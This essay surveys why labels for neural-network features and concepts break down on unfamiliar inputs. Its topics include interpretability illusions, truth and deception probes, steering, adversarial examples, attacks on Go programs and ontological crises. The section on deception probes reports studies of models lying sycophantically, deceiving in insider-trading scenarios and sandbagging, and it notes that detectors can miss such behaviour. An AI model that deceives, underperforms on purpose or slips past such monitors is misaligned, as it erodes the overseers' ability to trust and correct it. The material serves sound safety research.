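
An early warning about such labels came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The sentences from the question website Quora asked what songs meant. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels showed a character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

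The team then had annotators look for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Random sets of ten sentences were mixed in for comparison. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 14% of the random sets. But the pattern usually changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Randomly chosen directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of cases.

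Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect largely to the geometry of the activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences close together in a region tend to be similar. The sentences in one collection that activate a direction most strongly can therefore look alike even if the direction has no consistent meaning elsewhere.

A few directions were consistent across collections. For 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became either steadily more frequent in all four collections or steadily less frequent in all four as the neuron's activation rose. This share is small, but far larger than chance would produce.

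### Images made to activate a unit

Feature visualisation seems to avoid dependence on a dataset because it starts from random noise. A program adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible, and the researcher interprets the resulting image. But the image is usually unlike any photograph, so the unit may respond to it for reasons that don't apply to photographs. A similar search can produce inputs that fool a model.

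Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to what the unit detects in photographs. They added small circuits to an image classifier, each with a component that distinguished photographs from synthetic images 99.5% of the time. A unit in the altered network could respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

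Unaltered networks have a related problem. In the first two-thirds of an ordinary classifier's layers, the activations for photographs of a class were about as different from those for the class's visualisation as from those for photographs of other classes. The activations for the photographs and the visualisation became more similar only in the later layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing a unit's highest and lowest responses, and which images produce them, helps very little in predicting its responses to other images. Guessing the midpoint of the two responses for every other image keeps the error to at most half the difference between them. No other method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, although stronger assumptions about the unit can help. The researchers recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm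 them.

### Simplified versions of a network

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the directions along which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar data. They trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They then reduced the vectors that determine which positions the second layer attends to, using as few as four dimensions.

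On new strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, the original and simplified networks made the same prediction nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new arrangements, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions, so studying only the simplified version would lead someone to underestimate the original. A different simplification, which restricted the layer to its highest-scoring position, matched the original except on more deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate and would therefore lead to an overestimate.

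The same team found a similar gap in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java programs. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Simplifying a component that copies words from earlier in the program had the largest effect. When the next character belonged to a repeated word, the simplified and original versions agreed 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages.

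One possible reason is that a direction can vary little across familiar inputs and still matter for unfamiliar ones. In an example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network reduced to two directions still identified an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify a harder feature better than chance.

### Probes for truth and deception

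Much of the work since 2025 tests whether a probe trained on one kind of true or deceptive text works on another. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and on counting or arithmetic tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as sycophantic lies, in which a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe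 on deception in role-play, then tested it on insider trading scenarios and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements about cities (early layers) | Negated statements about cities | About 0 | Poulis and colleagues |
| One-step arithmetic | Simple factual statements | 0.96 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Counting with two cities | Counting with five cities | 0.57 | Poulis and colleagues |
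| Role-play deception | Insider trading, when asked to confirm | 0.87 | Yoo and Skapars |
| Role-play deception | Insider trading, in a report | 0.71 | Yoo and Skapars |
| Role-play deception | Sandbagging | 0.61 | Yoo and Skapars |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |

We would expect the score of about 0 if the early-layer probe detected whether a city and a country belong together. That rule would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, though the second is false. Middle-layer probes trained on the same simple statements also worked on negations.

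Most of the other low scores don't mean that the model lacks the relevant information. A probe trained directly on the five-city counts reached 0.82, and probes trained on each of the three deception tests reached between 0.87 and 0.95. Yoo and Skapars nearly matched these deception scores with the role-play probe by restricting it to between 8 and 15 directions, but they needed labelled examples of the new deception to choose the directions. They then had a language model choose directions using only the role-play data, by describing each direction and judging how well it would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the best restricted one on insider trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Even this partial success relied on the language model's prior knowledge of what deception has in common across settings.

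Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their kinds of data at once worked well on each. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that training on one kind of data fails to find it. This is a good reason not to take poor transfer as proof that a model has no general representation of truth. However, the combined training data included every kind of lie in the test, and they warn that new kinds may evade even a broadly trained detector. They can predict transfer between two kinds of data almost perfectly by comparing the probes trained on each, but this requires labelled examples of the new kind.

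The right label is also open to question in one of their test sets, where a user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers count true statements in this set as lies, because such statements violate the user's expectation. A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0, and a perfect detector of honesty in the researchers' sense would score 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, so they followed neither definition.

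Even a probe that scores well may have picked up the wording. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper warns that the probe may have detected the template. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well a classifier can do from wording alone. When trained on statements that one number is larger than another, this classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Earlier truth probes got 7% of those statements right in one model and 55% in a larger one.

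A better-chosen probe might have helped in all of these cases. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the activations themselves by training new probes on each altered version of the text. They added typos, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. The lower the probability the model assigned to the altered text, the worse the new probes separated true statements from false ones. This happened in all four model families, even on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Such texts are unusual but still within the support, so a label can start to fail well inside it.

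### Sparse autoencoder features on new data

Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, which might make the features less dependent on one dataset's quirks. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this with the concept of an answerable question. They searched 131,000 features of the language model Gemma 2 for those that best predicted whether a passage answered a question about it. The best features were correct about 80% of the time on similar questions, compared with 90% for a linear probe.

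Results on other data varied widely. Several features worked well on equations with known or unknown variables, and a few worked on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. The features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. An earlier layer had better features for some of these datasets, but the search missed them because they weren't among the best on the original questions. Combining several features improved results on familiar questions but not on new kinds of questions.

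*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares single features with ordinary probes on eight shifted datasets, some translated and some with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The features often generalised worse than the probes. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, a feature can correctly reject unfamiliar inputs while becoming much worse at detecting its concept in familiar ones. A feature's inactivity on an unfamiliar input is therefore weak evidence that its label is right.

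### Which features transfer

Many labels still hold when the data changes. Probes trained on any one of Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes for correct answers also transfer among three sets of factual questions, although the probe directions for most other pairs of tasks are nearly unrelated. Wording is unlikely to explain all of this transfer, since *How High Is 0.6?* finds that wording alone predicts truth little better than chance on most of the truth datasets it examines. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features gave better accuracy on shifted data than the original activations.

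Probes can also keep working after the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes for harmful requests that stayed about as accurate on later versions of the same model, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. On a separate set of prompts, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

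Probes generally seem to transfer better across topics than across changes in how the model must work out the answer or why it gives a false one. They transferred easily between facts about different subjects, but failed when the model had to count or when it lied to please a user. All the evidence comes from cases that researchers were willing to label. If people disagree about whether a new case counts as deception, a transfer score only measures agreement with whoever labelled it.

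### Internal states that no input produces

Researchers also test labels by changing activations and watching what happens. In activation steering, they add a vector v to the activations r while the network runs:

r̃ = r + λv

where λ sets the strength of the change. If v is a direction labelled "honesty" and the model's answers become more honest, the label seems to be confirmed. But the altered state r̃ may be one that the network would never reach by itself.

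Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered state almost always differs from every state a prompt can produce. A language model accepts only finitely many prompts up to its maximum length, so it has only finitely many natural states in a continuous space, and a steered state would have to land exactly on one of them. The squared distance between the steered state for one prompt and the natural state for another varies so smoothly with the network's weights (it is real-analytic) that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a null set of weights. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first possibility by showing that some weights make the distance positive. A network with random starting weights therefore has probability zero of producing a match, and ordinary training preserves this property. The result also covers the usual choice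 of steering vector v, the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts.

The theorem rules out only exact matches, and almost any tiny change moves a point off a finite set, so the theorem alone doesn't show that steered states are unusual in a way that matters. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, but their experiments suggest that the gap between steered and natural activations can be large. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. On three small models, it recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced ordinary behaviour when the team ran it without steering. The search considered only prompts of the original length.

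Training adjusts a network's later layers only on activations that inputs have produced. When steering alters those activations, the later layers' response extends what they learned, just as a classifier's response does on a picture outside the training support. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15. An intervention can even succeed through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, although *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes disagreement among researchers about how common this is. To stay closer to natural activations, some researchers replace activations with ones recorded on other inputs. Others train a model of natural activations and use it to move altered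 ones back towards them.

Steering can also show that a direction detects a concept well but controls the model's behavior poorly. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter model along their truth directions while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's preference for right over wrong answers, measured as a difference in log-probability, by an average of 0.05. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, even though directions of that kind had separated true from false statements across all the domains.

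## Adversarial inputs

Most of the unfamiliar inputs discussed so far came from someone's choice of dataset. An adversarial input is one that someone constructs to make a model's answer differ from the one people would give. In the best-known example, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

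Some adversarial inputs are altered photographs like the panda. Others look like nothing in nature, often just static, yet a classifier confidently labels them as something like "cat". Either kind could mean only that networks behave oddly outside the training support, or it could mean that a network has learned a different concept from people's and applies it to ordinary photographs too.

### How far altered photographs lie from the support

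CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, each with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the usual test of a CIFAR-10 classifier, in which an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. With the bell-curve camera noise considered earlier (a standard deviation of 0.01), the altered picture is technically inside the support. But changing every value by the full amount moves a picture about three times as far as noise normally does, and the chance that noise would move it that far is below one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. For practical purposes the picture is off-support, unless a slightly different scene would also have produced it.

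Distance from the support can't fully explain adversarial inputs, however. Random changes of the same size usually leave a classifier's answer unchanged, so the direction of the change matters. In reviewing rival explanations, Salvatore and colleagues also cite earlier work that found adversarial inputs on the thin surface where natural images lie.

### Training on labels that look wrong

An influential experiment from 2019 suggested that altered photographs exploit something that classifiers also use on ordinary ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if

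E[y · f(x)] > 0

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature can be very useful without being robust to small changes in the input. Suppose the lacquer on red bicycles has a faint grain that raises each of 10,000 pixel values by 0.02, and the lacquer on blue ones lowers each by 0.02. Other differences between photographs make each value vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so a single value is almost useless for telling the colour. The average of the 10,000 values has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and its sign gives the right colour for 97.7% of photographs. If someone lowers every value by 0.04 in the photographs of red bicycles, the sign gives the wrong colour for 97.7% of them, although the frames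 still look red.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and relabeled it as that class. A person would think nearly every label in the resulting collection was wrong. The researchers trained a new classifier on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the usual labels.

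| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures from a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The last row is the most surprising. Suppose the researchers altered every dog picture and labelled it "frog". A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier did far better than that, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations added. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of the right class. In a reply that Ilyas and colleagues cite, Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations also strengthen some robust features slightly, which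 accounts for a small part of the accuracy in the second row. This is unlikely to explain the last row, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class.

Training reinforces any feature that helps reduce the loss, whether or not people can see it. A network can therefore learn to recognise dogs partly by their shape and partly by a faint pattern. As long as the two appear together, its answers will mostly match people's. When a photograph is altered so that they no longer appear together, people still go by the shape, but the network's answer can follow the pattern. The half-and-half bicycle separates "go by the front" from "go by the rear" in much the same way.

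### Shared patterns and quirks of one network

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish altered photographs that use predictive patterns in the data from "bugs", which exploit a quirk of one trained network. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. If an alteration also changes the copies' answers, it probably uses a pattern they all learned from the data.

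By this measure, a sizeable share of the weakest successful alterations were bugs, while stronger ones mostly used shared patterns. The researchers also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered pictures, as they had with ordinary pictures during training. After these changes, pictures from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while pictures designed to fool one network and none of its copies returned to their original label 86% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that pictures of this second kind exist and that a new classifier can't learn the right classes from them. Bugs are therefore better evidence about a network's accidental extension near the support than about its concept on ordinary pictures.

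Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns. They rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on altered pictures with their original labels. A network given only ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures resisted some attacks. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network correctly classified only 2.0% of pictures under the usual attack, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contained fragile patterns.

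The patterns may also not be very general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. The patterns were of little use to these methods, while the features that people recognise remained useful. This suggests that the fragile patterns are shortcuts for one way of learning, although a pattern could be real but too faint to help fill in an image.

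If a network's concept differs from people's on the training support, some unaltered photographs should reveal the difference. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such photographs by comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on 50,000 ImageNet images. In one comparison, 4.3% of the images were classified correctly only by the adversarially trained network, and 10.0% only by the ordinary one. Blurring away fine detail in the first group corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's errors there, so the researchers argue that this detail had misled it.

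This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any two imperfect networks will disagree about some photographs. Zhang and colleagues also chose the group from photographs the ordinary network got wrong, so almost any change to the images would correct a few. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the group and added 873 new ones. The group's membership also depended heavily on the architecture. Many of the photographs may have been borderline cases for the network. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is better evidence that networks and people use different features on ordinary photographs, even when both give the same answer.

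### Artefacts and knowledge

If these patterns predict what a photograph shows, people may be wrong to ignore them. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this question with Goodman's puzzle about why people project "green" and not "grue". Quine's answer was that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, so the properties we find natural are ones that were useful to our ancestors. This gives us some reason to trust that sense, but it doesn't show that other properties would be worse for prediction. Quine also expected mature sciences to abandon the everyday notion of similarity. A network with a different sense of similarity might therefore detect real regularities that people miss. Buckner compares these to colours that some birds can see in plumage that looks dull to us.

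Buckner also warns against inferring that a pattern is real because it predicts well. Besides signal and noise, there are artefacts, which come from the way an instrument or method processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph shows where a bright light was, but the glowing discs were not in the scene. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump by about 9% of its height, however many waves we add. The overshoot helps us locate the jump but misrepresents the signal's height. Whether to call something an artefact also depends on our purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately.

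This distinction matters because accuracy on new photographs from the same distribution can't separate knowledge from artefacts. Both predict well there. Buckner proposes three other approaches:

- Find out which choices of architecture and training produce each type of feature, as engineers did when they traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to one step of the calculation.
- Look for the same feature with very different methods, since an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others.
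- Intervene on the feature to see whether anything else changes. In protein research, for instance, a pattern that helped chemists to produce a chosen fold would be more than an artefact.

The evidence on image classifiers is mixed by the second test. Networks with different architectures learn similar fragile patterns, which is why an alteration that fools one often fools another, but the patterns were of little use to self-supervised methods. The third test is harder to apply to photographs, because altering the faint pattern or the ears in a picture of a dog never changes the dog itself. Even a pattern that passed every test might be knowledge about dogs without being part of what people mean by "dog". Similarly, a DNA test is an excellent way to determine whether an animal is a dog, but we can't use it to decide what to call a picture that combines a dog's shape with another animal's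 texture.

### Interference between features

Two recent papers trace adversarial inputs to the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a reading of feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other features and represents interference. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference is small. Suppose that "dog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 other features. An ordinary picture that fully activates five of them adds 0.25 to the reading for "dog", which the network can learn to disregard. An altered picture that activates all 400 at a strength of only 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if "dog" were fully present.

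On this account, altered images will typically lie away from natural ones, because natural images don't activate features in the combinations that altered images do. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* and test the account in small networks. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the interference. As the researchers made the arrangements of features in different networks more alike, the share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%.

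The results for image classifiers depend on how tightly the researchers compressed the last layer. The predicted and actual effects of an attack on the other classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

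Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, treat as plausible the stronger claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In a standard image network, a strong attack raised the average number of active sparse autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Adversarial training also seemed to reduce superposition. But they had no way to change superposition directly in a network of that size, so they could not measure how much of the vulnerability it causes.

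Their account could also explain the experiment with wrong-looking labels differently. An altered picture may activate useful features of the new class by interference, so a network trained on it still learns those features. The faint pattern would then reflect how networks store their knowledge of dogs more than how dogs look.

### Static that a classifier calls a cat

Images that look like static are much more clearly off-support, because no photograph in the training distribution resembles them. Salvatore and colleagues studied all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random static and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the network's confidence in a class such as "cat", stopping when it passed 90%. This resembles feature visualisation, except that the search targets the network's final output.

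To measure how widely the resulting images were spread, they calculated

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the images along direction i. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any others, d is 10. For a class of natural CIFAR-10 pictures, d was about 10. For the images that a standard network confidently assigned to a class, it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. The network's "cat" thus takes in a vast number of images that no person would call a cat. Salvatore and colleagues think this also explains altered photographs, because a set that nearly fills the space of images passes close to every photograph, including those of dogs.

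Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had classes with fewer dimensions, though even the most resistant had around 250. The search sometimes produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but only in the lowest-dimensional classes of these networks. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because high dimension and closeness to other images are partly the same observation. The search starts from static and stops as soon as the network is confident, so if a tiny change is enough, the results will be spread out almost as widely as the static itself.

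Calling static a cat may also not be a mistake. A classifier with ten classes has to choose one, and it was trained only on pictures that belonged to one of them. It may have learned to pick the most likely class on the assumption that one of the ten is correct. Buckner describes a 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone that supports this reading. People looked at such nonsense images and guessed which label a machine had given each one, and they did better than chance for most of the images.

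This defence works less well for CLIP, a network that scores how well any image matches any text instead of choosing from a fixed list. Ordinary cat pictures score about 0.3 against a simple description of a cat, but Salvatore and colleagues found images that looked like static and scored at least 0.6 against "a photo of a cat". They also found such images for a meaningless string of letters. CLIP's scores on ordinary photographs are useful for many tasks, but these results show that a high score outside the support is no evidence that people would see a cat.

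### Circular groups in Go

People's answers determine what counts as a mistake on images, but in the board game Go the rules do. Players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. The program KataGo, which learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player and normally judges very well which groups are alive.

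*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent program that beat KataGo by exploiting groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo treated such a ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The opponent could still win when KataGo searched much further ahead, making ten million visits to its search tree before each move. One of the researchers learned to use the strategy without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

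Rings like these are probably rare in KataGo's self-play games, but they are not strictly outside the support, since self-play includes some random moves. The case also differs from the half-and-half bicycle because there is a right answer. KataGo's rule was different from the rule for "alive", though the two matched on almost every position that strong play produces.

The KataGo team added rings to the training data, which should have repaired the failure if it came only from missing examples. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three repairs: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent. Most of the reliable new attacks again used rings. The additional examples had corrected the programs'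 learned rule for some rings without teaching them the general concept, even though the rules of Go define it exactly.

### Whether human concepts do better

People also fail to distinguish many inputs that differ physically. For example, a suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light. Researchers call such pairs metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed metamers for networks to compare what networks and people treat as the same. They recorded a network's activations at some stage for a natural image, then adjusted random static until it produced almost the same activations there, so that everything the network computed afterwards, including its answer, was almost the same too.

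People assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories. They recognised most metamers from the early stages of a network, but did little better than chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks in the main tests. Results were similar for two networks that recognised spoken words and for networks trained without labels. Changes to training or architecture made some metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

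Feather and colleagues also found that people could recognise a network's metamers best when other networks could too. So the networks differ from one another, as well as from people, in what they ignore, as we would expect if the training data don't determine this. But because the search starts from static, the metamers from late layers are mostly far from any natural image. They are weak evidence about whether a network and a person use the same concept on ordinary photographs.

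The comparison is also one-sided, because nobody can read or adjust a person's neural activations precisely enough to run the same search. *MAME* describes a method that uses people's responses to guide the exploration of metamers. Researchers can also use a network to find alterations and then test them on people.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether small alterations to photographs of animals change how people categorize them. Volunteers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories. Alterations made with a standard network hardly affected their answers. But when the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make alterations of the same overall size, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. The researchers could also steer people to a category chosen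 in advance 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Random noise of this size doesn't have such effects. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference, so the short exposure doesn't seem to explain the results.

The alterations typically changed each colour value by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.03 in the usual CIFAR-10 test of classifiers. People needed changes about twice as large as adversarially trained networks did to be affected to the same degree. Human categories were therefore more stable than the networks', but much less stable than researchers had assumed.

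It is less clear that the volunteers were wrong. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the category of the original photograph. But an alteration that makes most people see a dog may have added something dog-like to the picture, so "dog" could be a reasonable answer. We can judge a network's answer by comparing it with what people say. When people's own answers change, we need another standard, such as what the camera was pointing at or what the same people would say after studying both versions, and these standards may give different answers.

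## Ontological crises

A classifier can process unfamiliar inputs such as half-and-half bicycles and patches of static because they are grids of pixels, like its training photographs. A different problem arises when a person or machine changes how it describes the world. Suppose the engineer replaces the camera with an instrument that lists the chemicals in a bicycle's paint. The old rule for "red" takes pixels, and the new descriptions contain none, so the rule gives no answer for any bicycle, even a familiar one.

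An agent's ontology is the set of states or entities it uses to model the world. Its goal may be a utility function, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) discusses the ontological crisis an agent faces when its goal refers to an ontology it has replaced. In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, the new model may not include atoms.

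The utility function U is defined on the old set of states, O₀, and has no values on the new set, O₁. The agent therefore needs a translation between the two sets before it can evaluate states in O₁. This differs from the case where some inputs lie off the support, in which a concept has settled values on part of a set and the question is what values it takes on the rest.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the outside world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. For example, an agent rewarded for a high thermometer reading could heat only the thermometer.

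### De Blanc's translation procedure

De Blanc works with finite state models. At each step the agent chooses an action, the world moves to a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probability of each new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each reading depends on the current state. A model with n states and s possible readings consists of an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and one s × n sensor matrix A. Every column of these matrices is a probability distribution. The actions and readings are the same in both ontologies, because the agent's body has not changed.

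The procedure looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map runs in this direction because U can evaluate only old states. It is stochastic, which means that it assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new utility of state j is then

U₁(j) = Σ φᵢⱼ · U₀(i)

where the sum runs over the old states i. If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.3 and to a worthless one otherwise, it is worth 3.

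De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should nearly be a one-to-one correspondence. To make this measurable, he introduces a second stochastic map from the old states to the new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse, and asks each model to simulate the other:

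- To predict the result of an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ.
- The same should work in the other direction, so φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.
- Both models should predict the same sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

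The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences of their columns. The procedure chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which the dimensions of the matrices don't allow. The version here follows the paper's explanation in words.)

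### The corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tests the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It assigns a utility of 1 to being at the right end and 0 to being anywhere else. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

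A simple search program, which started from random maps and improved them in small steps, found several local optima. The best result from ten runs was:

| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

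The right end keeps its value, as most people would expect. The sensor terms rule out some of the alternatives. If φ matched the fourth place with the old right end, the old model would predict the reading "right end" where the new model predicts "neither end", and the divergence would be infinite.

De Blanc mentions another, slightly less plausible answer, which is that perhaps the agent should stand one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same goal in the old corridor, but they refer to different places in the new one, much as "go by the front" and "go by the rear" give different answers for the half-and-half bicycle. The procedure selects the right end because the agent's sensors detect ends and not distances. This is correct if the programmers wanted the agent by a door at the far end,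 but not if they wanted it beside a machine three steps from the entrance.

Translating a state into the other model and back shows how much information the maps preserve. Each old place returns to itself with probability at least 0.85. The middle place of the new corridor returns to itself with probability only 0.276, because the old model had nothing that matched it. This loss of information doesn't harm a goal that concerns only the right end.

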